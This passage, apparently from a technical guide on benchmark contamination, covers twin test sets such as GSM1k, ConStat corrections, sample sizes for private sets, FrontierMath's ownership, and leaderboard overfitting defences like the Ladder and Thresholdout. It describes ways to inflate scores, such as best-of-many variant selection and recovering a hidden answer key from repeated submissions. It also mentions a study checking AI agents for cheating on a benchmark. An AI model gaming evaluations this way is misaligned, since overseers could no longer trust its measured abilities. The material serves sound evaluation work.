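The best-known example is GSM1k, a twin of the GSM8K mathematics problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write it without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After further checks, they selected problems so that answer sizes matched GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

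They tested in several ways whether GSM1k matches GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets. None of these checks is very precise, but together they make a large difference in difficulty unlikely.

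The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. With sets of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points for a model that scores around 75%, so chance doesn't explain an 8-point drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K items also tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorisation.

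The affected models could still do the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved over half of the new problems. The small drops among the strongest models don't prove that their training data was free of leaked items, because a model that would solve 95% of the items without a leak can gain at most 5 points from one.

GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. Top models had passed 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so evaluators can no longer assume that new models haven't seen it.

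### Correcting for a harder twin

A twin is rarely exactly as difficult as the original. Suppose a system scores 80% on the public set and 66% on its twin, and uncontaminated reference models lose 6 points on average. The twin's difficulty accounts for about 6 points of the system's 14-point drop, leaving an excess of about 8 points.

Clean models will also differ from one another. If the scores of nine reference models drop by an average of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3, the 95% range for one more clean model is about −1 to 13 points. The system's 14-point drop is just outside that range.

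The reference models should also be about as able as the system. Under the Rasch model, if a twin is 0.3 units harder than the original, a model's score drops by about 7 points if it scores 50% on the original, 5 points if it scores 80%, and 2 points if it scores 95%. Subtracting the average drop of much weaker models would therefore hide some of the inflation in a strong model's score.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, deal with this by replacing the average drop with a curve. They run a varied group of reference models on both sets, sort the scores on each set separately, and match the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. A smooth curve H through these pairs converts a score on the twin into the score expected on the original. The excess is

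δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the twin).

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the twin, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. To get a margin of error, they repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of both the reference models and the items.

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as this excess, whatever its cause, so it covers more than overlap. Three leading small models on a public leaderboard had an excess of about 9 points on GSM8K, and the researchers suggest that people may have chosen those models for their benchmark scores. Choosing models by score can create a gap even if no test data leaked. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict labels that were really coin flips. When judges found no cheating, accuracy was still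 lower on a hidden set than on the public one 69% of the time, although the median gap was only half a point.

The estimate also depends on which twin is used. Using new problems written by GPT-4 Turbo, Dekoninck and colleagues found an excess of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, which agrees with GSM1k's results for the Mistral family. They found no significant excess for Phi-2, which had dropped by 6 points on GSM1k, the human-written twin. When they used the MathQA benchmark instead, Phi-2's excess was 36 points. They attribute this to MathQA's format, which required an immediate answer without room to reason. A team that wants to measure a leak should therefore use a twin with the same format as the original benchmark.

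### When the reference models have seen the items too

If the reference models gained from the same leak, the correction removes some of the inflation the team is trying to measure. Suppose 1 point of their 6-point drop comes from the twin's difficulty and 5 come from their own leaks. The system's true excess is then 13 points, but the team would report 8.

Dekoninck and colleagues point out that this error makes the test less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated. They also argue that an excess relative to other models is enough for choosing between models. But a team that wants to know whether a system can solve 70% of a type of problem needs the absolute figure, and the error makes the system look more capable than it is.

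To look for contaminated reference models, they tested each one against the others. They removed Mistral 7B but, to avoid raising the false-alarm rate for other models, kept two Llama models they thought were probably contaminated. This check can find one contaminated model among clean ones, but it can't find a leak that affected all the models equally. The safest references are models trained before the items were published, although these are likely to be the weakest.

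### Training models on test items deliberately

Controlled experiments can show how accurate these estimates are. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, on half of a benchmark's items and measured the gap in scores between that half and the other half. They varied the number of passes through the training data, the learning rate, the share of test items in that data, and whether the items were reworded. They had 61 models after excluding failed runs.

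Using new problems as the twin, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 models. Its estimates explained 94% of the variation in the true gap. The one model it missed was trained at a lower learning rate, and its score was inflated by only about 5 points.

A reworded twin worked less well than new problems. Among the GSM8K models in which it detected contamination, new problems gave an inflation estimate 2.28 times as large on average, so rewording captured less than half of the inflation. The models it missed had trained on reworded items or had seen the items only once. One pass raised scores on the leaked problems, but the gain carried over to rewordings of them. Real leaks probably often look like this, so a team should write new problems rather than rephrase the old ones.

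These experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary leak. Their test items came at the end of training, whereas items leaked through a web crawl are a tiny part of a much larger body of text, and later training may erase their effect.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. A larger model may memorise an item after fewer repetitions, but it also gains less from memorising because it can solve more items without having seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model in which Zhang and colleagues found no sign of inflation. They think Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, and suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

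The developer could measure all this directly with the copy that it trains on spare items to check the detection methods. It would randomly assign those items to groups that the copy sees zero, one, four or sixteen times, some items early in training and others late, and then finish training as usual. Random assignment ensures that the seen items aren't systematically easier than the unseen ones. Detecting an effect of 7 points would require about 400 items per group if the copy solves about 60% of them.

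### Modified tasks

Writing a twin for a long programming task takes a lot of work, so some evaluators change existing tasks instead. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. One small change, for example, requires lowercase filenames. An agent that reproduces a memorized solution to the original task should fail the updated tests.

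*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper's conclusion that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks is plausible, but the modified tasks may also be harder. If each modification adds one requirement that DeepSeek meets 90% of the time, its score would fall from 75.8% to 68.2% even without memorisation. That is more than half of the observed drop. The drop can also understate the inflation, because an agent can still reuse most of a memorised solution on a modified task.

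The replication reports score drops without correcting them against clean reference models, so the two models can only be compared with each other. If the changes made every task harder by the same amount on the Rasch scale, DeepSeek's drop would predict a score of 73.4% for Kimi on the modified tasks, and Kimi's excess drop would be about 5 points. But DeepSeek may have overfitted too, in which case both models' scores are inflated by more than this comparison shows.

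Epoch AI says that, to limit contamination, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects. Direct copying is therefore less likely than with tasks taken from public code, though the tasks could have leaked after publication.

### How certain the drop is

With one attempt per task and no link between the two sets, the 95% margin on DeepSeek's drop would be

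1.96 × √((0.758 × 0.242 + 0.625 × 0.375) / 89) = 13.4 points.

The 13.3-point drop would then be just small enough for chance to explain. But this calculation treats the two versions of each task as unrelated, although a task that is hard in one version will usually be hard in the other.

Pairing each task with its modified version removes much of that noise. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each version and solves 50 tasks in both, 17 only in the original and 5 only in the modified version. Only the last two groups contribute to the difference. If their sizes are a and b, the margin for n tasks is

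1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n,

or 9.9 points here.

Repeated attempts reduce the luck in each task's result. In this example, the variance of the drop across tasks is about 0.23. If 0.09 of that comes from luck in the original runs and 0.11 from luck in the modified runs, the remaining 0.03 is real variation in how much the changes matter. Four attempts at each original task and two at each modified task would then reduce the total to 0.03 + 0.09/4 + 0.11/2, or about 0.11.

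| Analysis of 89 tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sets, one attempt | 13.4 points |
| Paired tasks, one attempt | 9.9 points |
| Paired tasks, four attempts at originals and two at modified tasks | 6.8 points |
| Paired tasks, unlimited attempts | 3.6 points |

The replication used four attempts per task on one version of the tasks and two on the other. The 6.8-point margin is only an illustration, because it relies on an invented split of the variance. The real margin is still probably well below 13.4 points, and the drop is unlikely to be chance. More attempts can't reduce the margin to zero, because the 89 tasks are a sample. They also can't show whether the modified tasks are harder.

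### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from training on the items themselves. People disagree about whether benchmaxxing is a problem.

Practising a type of task is a legitimate way to learn it. If customers want an agent that can work at a command line, training it on thousands of command-line tasks is the obvious approach, and a higher score on new tasks of that kind reflects a real improvement.

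The objection is that people usually read a benchmark score as evidence of something broader. A high score on programming tasks may be good evidence of general problem-solving ability if the model never practised them, but much weaker evidence if it practised little else. Practice also distorts comparisons with a reference class if the reference models didn't practise. Their results make the items look harder than they are for the new model, so its estimated ability will be too high for any other kind of task.

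Searching for overlap can't determine how much it inflates a score. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 evaluation items, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. These checks are a sensible precaution against leaks, but a training task can pass all of them and still teach the exact procedure that a test requires.

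*GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience of business tasks. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks. If the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, an agent could improve by reusing a template. If they were unrelated to the test tasks, a lack of improvement would not be evidence about the agent's ability to learn. The designers therefore spread individual rules across the training tasks, combine them differently in the test tasks, and specify what should carry over and what changes.

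A team that didn't control the training can look at how far the improvement extends. The scores in this invented example are already corrected for difficulty:

| Model | Public items | New items of the same kind | Different tests of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66% | 64% |
| B | 80% | 79% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 79% | 78% |

Model A has probably memorised some of the public items. Model B can solve this kind of task, but its score is weak evidence of the wider ability. Model C's score is evidence that it can solve this kind of task and that it has the wider ability. Dekoninck and colleagues consider a pattern like Model B's the least serious form of contamination, but their result for Phi-2 on MathQA shows that a change of format can also produce the same pattern.

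B's 80% is legitimate as long as the team claims only that the model can do tasks of this kind. To compare general ability, the team could give every model the same practice before the test, if the developers allow further training. When the test is for a dangerous capability, practice is often desirable because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do if somebody trained it for that purpose.

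## Building a held-out set

The developer found 50 of the team's 200 set-aside items in the new model's training data, so the team can no longer treat the 200 as held out and has to write new items. The team should first decide what it wants to show with the new items, because this choice can change the number it needs by a factor of eight.

### Deciding what the set should show

If the team only wants to report how well the new model solves a kind of problem, one private set is enough. For a model that solves 70% of the items, about 320 items give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. To find out whether the model's score on public items is inflated, the team needs a public set and a private set of equal difficulty, and many more items in total.

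If correct answers change over time, the claim also needs a date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 legal questions built from the decisions of three Thai courts. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister died. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so the same claim would succeed under current law. The benchmark grades every answer by the law in force on the day of the decision, so the correct answer for this case is still "no".

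A held-out set can go out of date over the years a team hopes to use it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. In the larger part of their earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations went out of date within two years.

### Writing and checking the items

A team at Meta produced 820 reasoning problems, published 615 and kept 205 private (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026, *GIM*). In one problem, a historian asks where a meeting took place and supplies a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery.

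Experts wrote the problems without help from language models and could not copy from competitions or other sources. Each problem was meant to be too hard for at least two of three leading models. Reviewers then checked in two rounds that every problem had a single clear answer. The work took about 11 hours per problem, or 9,000 hours in total.

The ban on copying also guards against derivative contamination. The reference answers in NitiBench+, by contrast, come from court decisions, which a model may have read if they are online. During the test, however, the NitiBench+ search tool covers statutes and not the web.

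The team should finish checking the items before dividing them into public and private sets. Otherwise readers may report errors in the public set while the same kinds of error remain in the private one. If 5% of the private answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 70% of the problems loses about 3.5 points there, which would look like contamination.

The same goes for filtering. Meta applied its difficulty rule to all 820 problems, so the rule shouldn't make either set harder than the other. But as with Humanity's Last Exam, the scores don't measure accuracy on such problems in general.

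### How many items each set needs

To detect a gap d between two sets of equal size, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

items, where p is the model's accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,300. For sets of different sizes, the smallest gap that the team can detect with the same reliability is

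d = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

| Public and private items | Smallest detectable gap at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 615 and 205, as in GIM | 10.3 points |
| 410 and 410 | 9.0 points |
| 500 and 500 | 8.1 points |
| 1,319 and 1,205, as in GSM8K and GSM1k | 5.1 points |
| 1,300 and 1,300 | 5.0 points |

The smaller set limits how small a gap the comparison can detect. With 205 private items, even an unlimited number of public ones would only reduce the detectable gap to 9.0 points. Sets of 615 and 205 items would detect an 8-point drop, similar to the largest drops on GSM1k, only 58% of the time.

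These figures assume one attempt per item, marked right or wrong. GIM gives partial credit and averages five attempts, so it can probably detect somewhat smaller gaps.

At 11 hours per item, two sets of 1,300 would take 28,600 hours, or about 13 years of one person's work. The 320 items needed for a plain score would take about 3,500 hours. Few teams have time for the larger project, so a small private set is mostly useful for measuring the model directly and for detecting when the public score is severely inflated.

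### Splitting the items and matching their difficulty

Items that share a passage, a template or a court case belong in the same set. NitiBench+ items contain 2.4 sub-questions on average, and splitting an item's sub-questions between the public and held-out sets would reveal part of the case.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues drew a private test set of 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law, and released a validation set "of the same shape". If that set also has about 500 items, roughly 670 of the 1,670 items belong to neither set. A team can keep leftover items like these unpublished and use them to replace items that leak. Equal shares make it easy to compare areas, but the overall score then measures performance in an average area of law rather than on an average case.

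Randomly splitting 820 items into 615 public and 205 private ones typically leaves the two sets differing in difficulty by about 2.4 points, if the chance of solving an item has a standard deviation of 30 points across items. The team can reduce this difference by estimating each item's difficulty from the reference models' answers, sorting the items by difficulty and cutting the list into blocks of four. It then randomly picks one item from each of the 205 blocks for the private set. If the difficulty estimates were perfect, the smallest detectable gap would fall from 10.3 to 7.8 points.

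When items are related, the team has to sort and draw whole groups rather than individual items. It should leave the new model's answers out of this step, because using them could hide the gap the team wants to measure.

Next, the team runs the reference models on both sets before it publishes anything. Any gap comes from difficulty or chance, since no model can have trained on the items. Meta's team did this with 47 configurations of 22 models. The median gap between a configuration's public and private results was 0.13 units on an ability scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3 units, and 95% of the gaps were below about 0.45.

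These results are a useful baseline, but they suggest that Meta's planned threshold for reviewing models is too low. Patel and colleagues intend to review any model whose gap exceeds two standard errors. Their 95% intervals on all 820 items are about ±0.05, which implies a threshold of about 0.12 for the two smaller sets. More than half of the configurations would have exceeded that without having seen any of the items, probably because the formula counts five judges' marks for the same answers as separate evidence. A threshold near 0.45, based on the clean results, would be safer.

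Meta's team also recalibrated the items 47 times, leaving out one configuration each time. The omitted configuration's estimated ability never changed by more than 0.063 units. This suggests that ability estimates would be stable for new settings of a known model, but it is weaker evidence for a new model, because other settings of the omitted model often remained in the calibration.

### What each design leaves open

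A private set is one of several ways to test a model on unfamiliar items.

| Design | Main cost | Contamination that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Outsiders can't check the items | Derivative, temporal and distributional; direct if someone with access leaks the items or trains on them |
| Public with a private twin | Two sets to write and match | Direct in the public set, where the twin can reveal it; the other types may affect both sets equally |
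| Newer than the training cutoff | Continual writing | Derivative and distributional; direct for models trained later; acquired if the model can search the web |
| Regenerated from templates | Fewer independent items than it seems | Distributional, because a model can learn the template |
| Questions public, answers withheld | Outsiders can check the questions but not the answer key | Direct, if someone solves the questions and trains on the solutions; acquired, if someone posts them online |

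When a benchmark keeps adding new items, the number that are clean for a given model depends on when its training data ended. If the benchmark adds 100 items a month, a model whose training data ended three months ago has 300 clean items, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points at 70% accuracy. A fair comparison of several models can use only the items newer than the latest cutoff among them, and the team has to trust the cutoff dates that developers publish. LiveBench follows this approach by replacing its questions regularly, and Patel and colleagues note that its operating costs are substantial.

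With a template, a program can easily produce thousands of versions of a word problem by changing the numbers, but a model that can solve one version can often solve the rest. If 50 templates produce 20 items each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 items measure accuracy about as precisely as 95 independent ones. An error in one template also makes all 20 of its answer keys wrong.

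Withholding only the answers works best when the questions are too hard to answer cheaply, because a developer that can see the questions can hire experts to answer them or train on a stronger model's answers.

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions, divides its tasks into sets with different levels of access. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' services, so those tasks reach the developers' servers. It reserves the private set for competition entries that run without internet access. The private set is therefore the best protected, but it can't be used to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

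### FrontierMath and its owner

A "private" set may still be accessible to the company whose models it tests. FrontierMath consists of difficult, original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. That set of 50 was still being finalised at the time, and OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

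Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and revealed OpenAI's role around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI used o3's score of 25.2% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0%, in its marketing. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved. Epoch has acknowledged that its agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

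Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems (*AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). None of these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but OpenAI could keep it and still choose the model version that scores best on the problems.

The 50 withheld solutions offer some protection because Epoch can compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the 250 that OpenAI has in full. But with so few problems, Epoch could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more at 70% accuracy. A written agreement covering model selection as well as training would have taken little effort and protected more.

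### Privacy and undetected errors

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can survive in a private set. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%.

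The corrected version of FrontierMath appeared in June 2026, nineteen months after the original announcement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Of the 338 that remain, 12 are public. Epoch states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

Outsiders might have found these errors sooner if they could have read the problems. Zhai and colleagues could review all of Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. But publishing problems doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them carefully. SWE-bench Verified was public from 2024, and OpenAI didn't publish its audit of the tests until 2026.

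A team can get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by publishing a small random sample of its private items. If a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors, a random dozen would have included at least one of them about 99% of the time, and four on average. The sample has to be random because builders who choose their own examples will pick ones they are sure of. If readers find errors in 5 of 50 published items, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 3% and 22%, and the builders know they need to check the rest.

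Readers may miss some errors, particularly when each problem takes an expert several hours. For a set of a few hundred items, it is probably worth the money to pay independent experts, under a confidentiality agreement, to solve all of them. The team loses no items that way, although each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., ICML 2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks among the 60 text benchmarks it studied. Private benchmarks might be expected to stay useful for longer, since developers can't train on them directly.

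They measured saturation by how hard it is to tell the top models apart. If R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are almost the same. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, these scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if the benchmark had √500 (about 22) items, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. With the full 500 items, the index would be only 0.14. The choice has little effect on how the 60 benchmarks rank, but a large effect on how many count as saturated. By the study's measure, 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation.

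The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the result could have been due to chance, since four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study therefore can't rule out that privacy helps a lot, and Patel and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that private test sets offer no protection. The study also compares benchmarks at a single point in time, so it doesn't directly measure how fast either kind saturates.

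The study provides even less evidence about contamination. A private benchmark saturates when several models legitimately learn to solve its items, and its scores are then still valid. Contamination can also lower the index if it raises only one model's score, because the gap between the top models then grows. ERNIE scored well above the three models it was compared with on the leaked benchmarks, so those benchmarks would have seemed better at distinguishing models than they were.

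LiveBench is updated regularly to limit contamination, yet it has a saturation index of 0.99, with the top models close together at about 79%. New questions can replace leaked ones without separating models of similar ability. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets, harder items and regular updates. The team's reserve should therefore include items that all 12 reference models fail and that experts have confirmed are solvable, because replacing leaked items with others of the same difficulty won't help once the new models solve nearly all of them.

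## Protecting a held-out set in use and reporting the result

Even if nobody publishes the private test items, a developer can learn about them from reported scores, or from its own servers if the model runs there. The model may also find answers in files or on websites during the test.

### The best of twenty variants

A developer can get an inflated score from a private set without learning anything about its items. Suppose it sends the team 20 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and announces only the best result. With 400 items, each score has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the announced score will be about 4.3 points too high.

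Variants of one model usually fail many of the same items, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the average excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Equally good variants | Excess with independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
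| 100 | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |

To remove the bias, the team can score the winning variant on items that weren't used to choose it. Rerunning the same 400 items isn't enough, because part of the winner's lead comes from which items happen to be in the set.

### How scores reveal a hidden test

A developer can gain more by using each score to decide what to submit next. This is adaptive overfitting, in which the model gradually fits one particular test set even though the developer never sees the items.

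*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. In a contest with yes/no questions, an entrant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of those sheets. On average, the kept sheets agree with the hidden key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 400 questions and 400 random sheets, the final sheet would score about 71% on those questions and 50% on new ones.

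An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict a random label from 10,000 random variables. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the same held-out data, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

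The ARC Prize competitions ran this risk for years. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and reported about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that entrants can infer what the hidden tasks are like by modifying a program and seeing how its score changes. For example, if adding a routine for rotating shapes raises a program's score from 20 to 22, about two of the hidden tasks probably involve rotation. Neither paper measures how much this inflated the results.

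The organisers' solution was to use one set for scores during a competition and another for the final ranking. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each set has 120 tasks. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, also bases its final rankings on data not used for the public leaderboard.

Detailed feedback is much riskier than a total score. If the items had four options each and the team returned a result for every item, a developer could recover the whole answer key in three submissions by answering A throughout, then B, then C. The team should therefore publish a full response table for private items only after retiring them.

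### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a simple rule for limiting what entrants learn. The organiser sets a minimum step and follows this procedure for each submission:

1. Score the submission on the held-out set.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

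Suppose the step is 2 points and a developer's submissions score 70.4%, 71.5%, 72.6% and 73.8%. The organiser publishes 70%, 70%, 72% and 72%. Changing one answer in a 400-item set moves the score by only 0.25 points, so the published score usually stays the same and the developer can't tell whether the change was right.

The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on an ordinary leaderboard, but with the cube root of the logarithm of that number under the Ladder. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the worst-case error by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard, but by only about 1.3 under the Ladder.

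A second version of the rule compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and uses the standard error of the difference as the step, so the organiser doesn't have to choose one. If two models are about equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 60 of 400 items, the step is about 1.9 percentage points.

With the Ladder, developers don't find out about small but real improvements, and the organiser has to prevent entrants from using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts each entrant uses. Entrants do use several accounts in real contests. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a medical-imaging contest, who found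 several accounts with identical scores on many test cases and removed the duplicates.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, often releases no new number at all. It compares the score on the held-out data with an estimate that the analyst already has, usually from the training data. A team with matched public and private sets could use the public score as that estimate:

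1. Score the model on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the team adds a little random noise, return the public score.
3. If they differ by more, return the private score with some noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout would usually report 76% to a developer with a public score of 76% and a private score of 74%. If the private score were 66%, it would report something close to 66%. A developer whose public score is accurate therefore learns only that the two scores roughly agree. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout with the same threshold stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data, although its reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points.

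Most evaluation teams have too few items for the mathematical guarantee. For 100 queries, a maximum error of 10 points and 95% confidence, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires more than a million held-out items, even if the budget allows only one correction. They used less strict settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. A team with 400 items can still use the idea, but reporting few scores will protect the held-out set more.

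### How harmful reuse is in practice

Most entrants don't attack the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality in which 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 test examples for the public leaderboard and another 8,400 for the final ranking. There was little sign of overfitting, and the leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples than on those used for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who only check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

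Results from replicated test sets support this too. Popular benchmarks stayed useful after years of reuse, and image classifiers' rankings carried over to new data better than their accuracies did. This is somewhat reassuring for a team that wants to know which model is better, but less so for one that wants to claim a model solves 70% of a type of problem. Many of these older test sets were also far larger than 400 items, which makes overfitting harder.

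### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. New prompts arrive every day, so there is no fixed set of items to memorise, but developers can still benefit from choosing the best of many model variants.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the best rating would be about two standard errors too high. Independence is more plausible here than on a fixed test, because each variant gets different prompts and voters. Meta's variants probably differed in quality, though, so some of its gain may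 have been real.

The developers also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data therefore helps a model do well on similar prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that any particular company trained on it to that extent.

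The organisers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users while officially listing only 47 as retired, so the site's reference class was changing without users' knowledge. Singh and colleagues argue that such removals make ratings less reliable, because the rating method relies on assumptions about which models are compared with each other.

Their recommendations include publishing every score, even for private variants, and limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. On the team's 400 items, the best of three equally good variants would score at most about 1.9 points too high, which is less than the standard error. But a developer could test three variants every month, so the team should also limit the total number of variants. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Chatbot Arena.

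### Sending items to the developer

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the team has to send the items there to test it. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that this creates some risk of leakage for the semi-private tasks. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 data sets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces.

The team can ask for no-retention terms, under which the developer deletes the items and answers after the run. The terms should also forbid the developer from using them for training or for choosing between model versions. Such an agreement is better than nothing, but the team usually can't check whether the developer keeps to it, so it should send only the questions and keep the answer key and scoring program on its own computers.

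CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics challenges, also applies this separation to outside evaluators. Zhu, Tian and colleagues published one challenge with its solution and kept the other 70 solutions private (*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, 2025). Their online server grades answers automatically, so other groups can test new models without seeing the solutions. The grading program converts each answer into a standard form, then checks numbers, formulas or short pieces of code against the solution, allowing for numerical error where appropriate.

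The answers must also be hard to guess, because an evaluator could otherwise find them by submitting repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues therefore avoid questions whose answer might be 0, ½ or π and ask for answers such as lists of decimal numbers.

Cioppa and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a golden sample. An independent party must hold the items, share them with no developer and never release them, even after the evaluation. The developer must therefore hand over its model or run it in an environment the evaluator controls. Even then, they warn, every score the evaluator returns makes the sample a little less secret. They also note that developers may have little confidence in results on data they can't inspect.

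If the team has to use a developer's service, it can record which items it sent and treat them as exposed for that developer's later models. It can also check for leaks by sending a random 200 of its 400 items, withholding the other 200 until the developer's next model is released, and then testing that model on both halves. If the model does better on the items sent earlier, they may have leaked. At an accuracy of 70%, the team could reliably detect only a gap of about 13 points or more.

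### Answers in the test environment

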